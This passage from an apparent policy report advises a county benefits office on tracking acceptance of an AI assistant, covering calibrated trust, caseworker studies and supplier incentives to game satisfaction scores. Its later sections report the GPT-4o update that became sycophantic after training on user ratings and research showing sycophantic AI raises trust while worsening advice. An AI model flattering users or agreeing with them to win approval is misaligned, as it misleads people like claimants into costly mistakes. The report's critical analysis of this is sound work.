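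Complaints can rise for a good reason, such as a simpler complaint form, so the office should also report how many complaints it upheld and how long it took to correct mistakes. It should also report how many people answered each survey question. For example, the Government Digital Service reports that 73 percent of surveyed app users found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64 percent were satisfied, based on 45 responses in a pilot with 641 users. The 95 percent interval for usefulness is about 59 to 84 percent, which doesn't account for the possibility that satisfied users were more likely to reply.

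As with YouGov's brand scores for Waymo, the office should publish favourable and unfavourable answers separately. A Net Promoter Score is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who rate it poorly. The Los Angeles chatbot scored 11, and 40 percent would recommend it, so about 29 percent must have rated it poorly.

### Why acceptance doesn't show that a system deserves trust

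People can accept an unreliable system and reject a reliable one. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. Their standard is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* would presumably have reported high acceptance of their navigation system in a survey taken after it had malfunctioned. They still trusted it, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

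Gosciak and colleagues found both misuse and disuse among caseworkers who help people claim food benefits. They gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. Thirty-one saw no suggestions and answered 49 percent correctly on average. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 percent. With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers scored 27 percentage points higher than those without suggestions. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers from 75 to 30 percent. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65 percent right, because they often rejected correct suggestions.

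The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. A tracker that asked these caseworkers about trust would have provided almost no information about which version to keep.

In this test, caseworkers who thought their chatbot was more accurate scored higher, probably because even the worst chatbot did about as well as caseworkers working alone. The same trust in a chatbot worse than its users would have lowered their scores. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, so wrong suggestions may do less harm in real work, where caseworkers can check the rules.

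The county office can measure calibration by checking a sample of suggestions and recording whether caseworkers followed them. Suppose 850 of 1,000 suggestions are correct, and the office tries two changes to the screen:

| Invented figures | Correct suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | All suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 595 of 850 (70%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 70% |
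| More confident wording | 765 of 850 (90%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 90% |
| Source shown beside each answer | 765 of 850 (90%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 81% |

Acceptance is highest with the confident wording, but people follow three times as many errors as they do when the screen shows the source. An office that compared the screens only on acceptance (the right-hand column) would therefore choose the wrong one.

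Ratings may also fail to reflect improvements. Nearly 70 percent of users found the 2023 prototype of GOV.UK Chat useful, compared with 73 percent in the later app pilot, although its developers had raised its accuracy considerably by then. The users were different and the later sample was tiny, so the true change in ratings could have been larger. Even so, these two ratings don't show how much more accurate the chatbot had become.

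### When a provider gains from a higher score

A provider that earns money or praise for a higher acceptance score has a reason to raise the score in the easiest way. Suppose the county's supplier gets a bonus when 80 percent of users are satisfied. In 1,000 conversations, the assistant answers 880 questions and fails to answer 120. Of the people who got an answer, 80 percent are satisfied, compared with 20 percent of the others, so overall satisfaction is 73 percent. The supplier can reach 80 percent by showing the rating form only after an answered question.

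A supplier paid a bonus for satisfaction could also make the assistant faster at the expense of accuracy. When the Government Digital Service simulated quicker replies, satisfaction rose, but its developers still put accuracy first and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds.

A more serious problem arises when developers train the model on approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act on impulse. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings were probably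 only part of the cause.

Experiments suggest that people may reward this behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. It also increased their trust in the AI, according to a summary of the 2025 preprint. A tracker that measured only trust would have given the sycophantic AI a higher score, even though its advice was worse.

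In a benefits office, a pleasing answer may cause harm that appears months later. Gosciak and colleagues use the example of a client who receives a cash gift from a relative, which counts as income. If the assistant agrees with a claimant that she needn't report such a gift, she may give the answer a thumbs-up and later receive a demand for repayment. The county can reduce this risk by keeping the tracker independent of the supplier, not using its scores to set bonuses or train models, and asking people about an answer again after they know how their claim turned out.

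### The case for tracking acceptance anyway

Accuracy tests don't measure whether people will use the assistant. If claimants distrust correct answers, some may miss payments they are entitled to, and the office will keep paying for a tool that helps few people. The office also can't use accuracy tests alone to decide whether callers should have the right to speak to a person, because that depends partly on what claimants want. Claimants should be heard even when they are wrong about how often the assistant makes mistakes.

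People's reactions can also expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's own tests of the GPT-4o update had generally looked good, but user feedback after the release was among the signals that led the company to withdraw it. The same kind of feedback had probably helped cause the problem when OpenAI treated it as a score to increase. After the release, staff treated it as a reason to examine the model's behaviour.

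Regular surveys also reach people who would never complain. In Amsterdam, criticism from advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers led the city to suspend its welfare-checking system. Applicants without such allies may find it much harder to get a faulty system changed. The county office could ask a random sample of claimants every six months whether they understood the assistant's last answer and could challenge it. It may then learn of a problem before anyone organises a campaign. The office would still have to check the assistant's answers itself, because a survey can show that claimants are unhappy but not whether the assistant was wrong.
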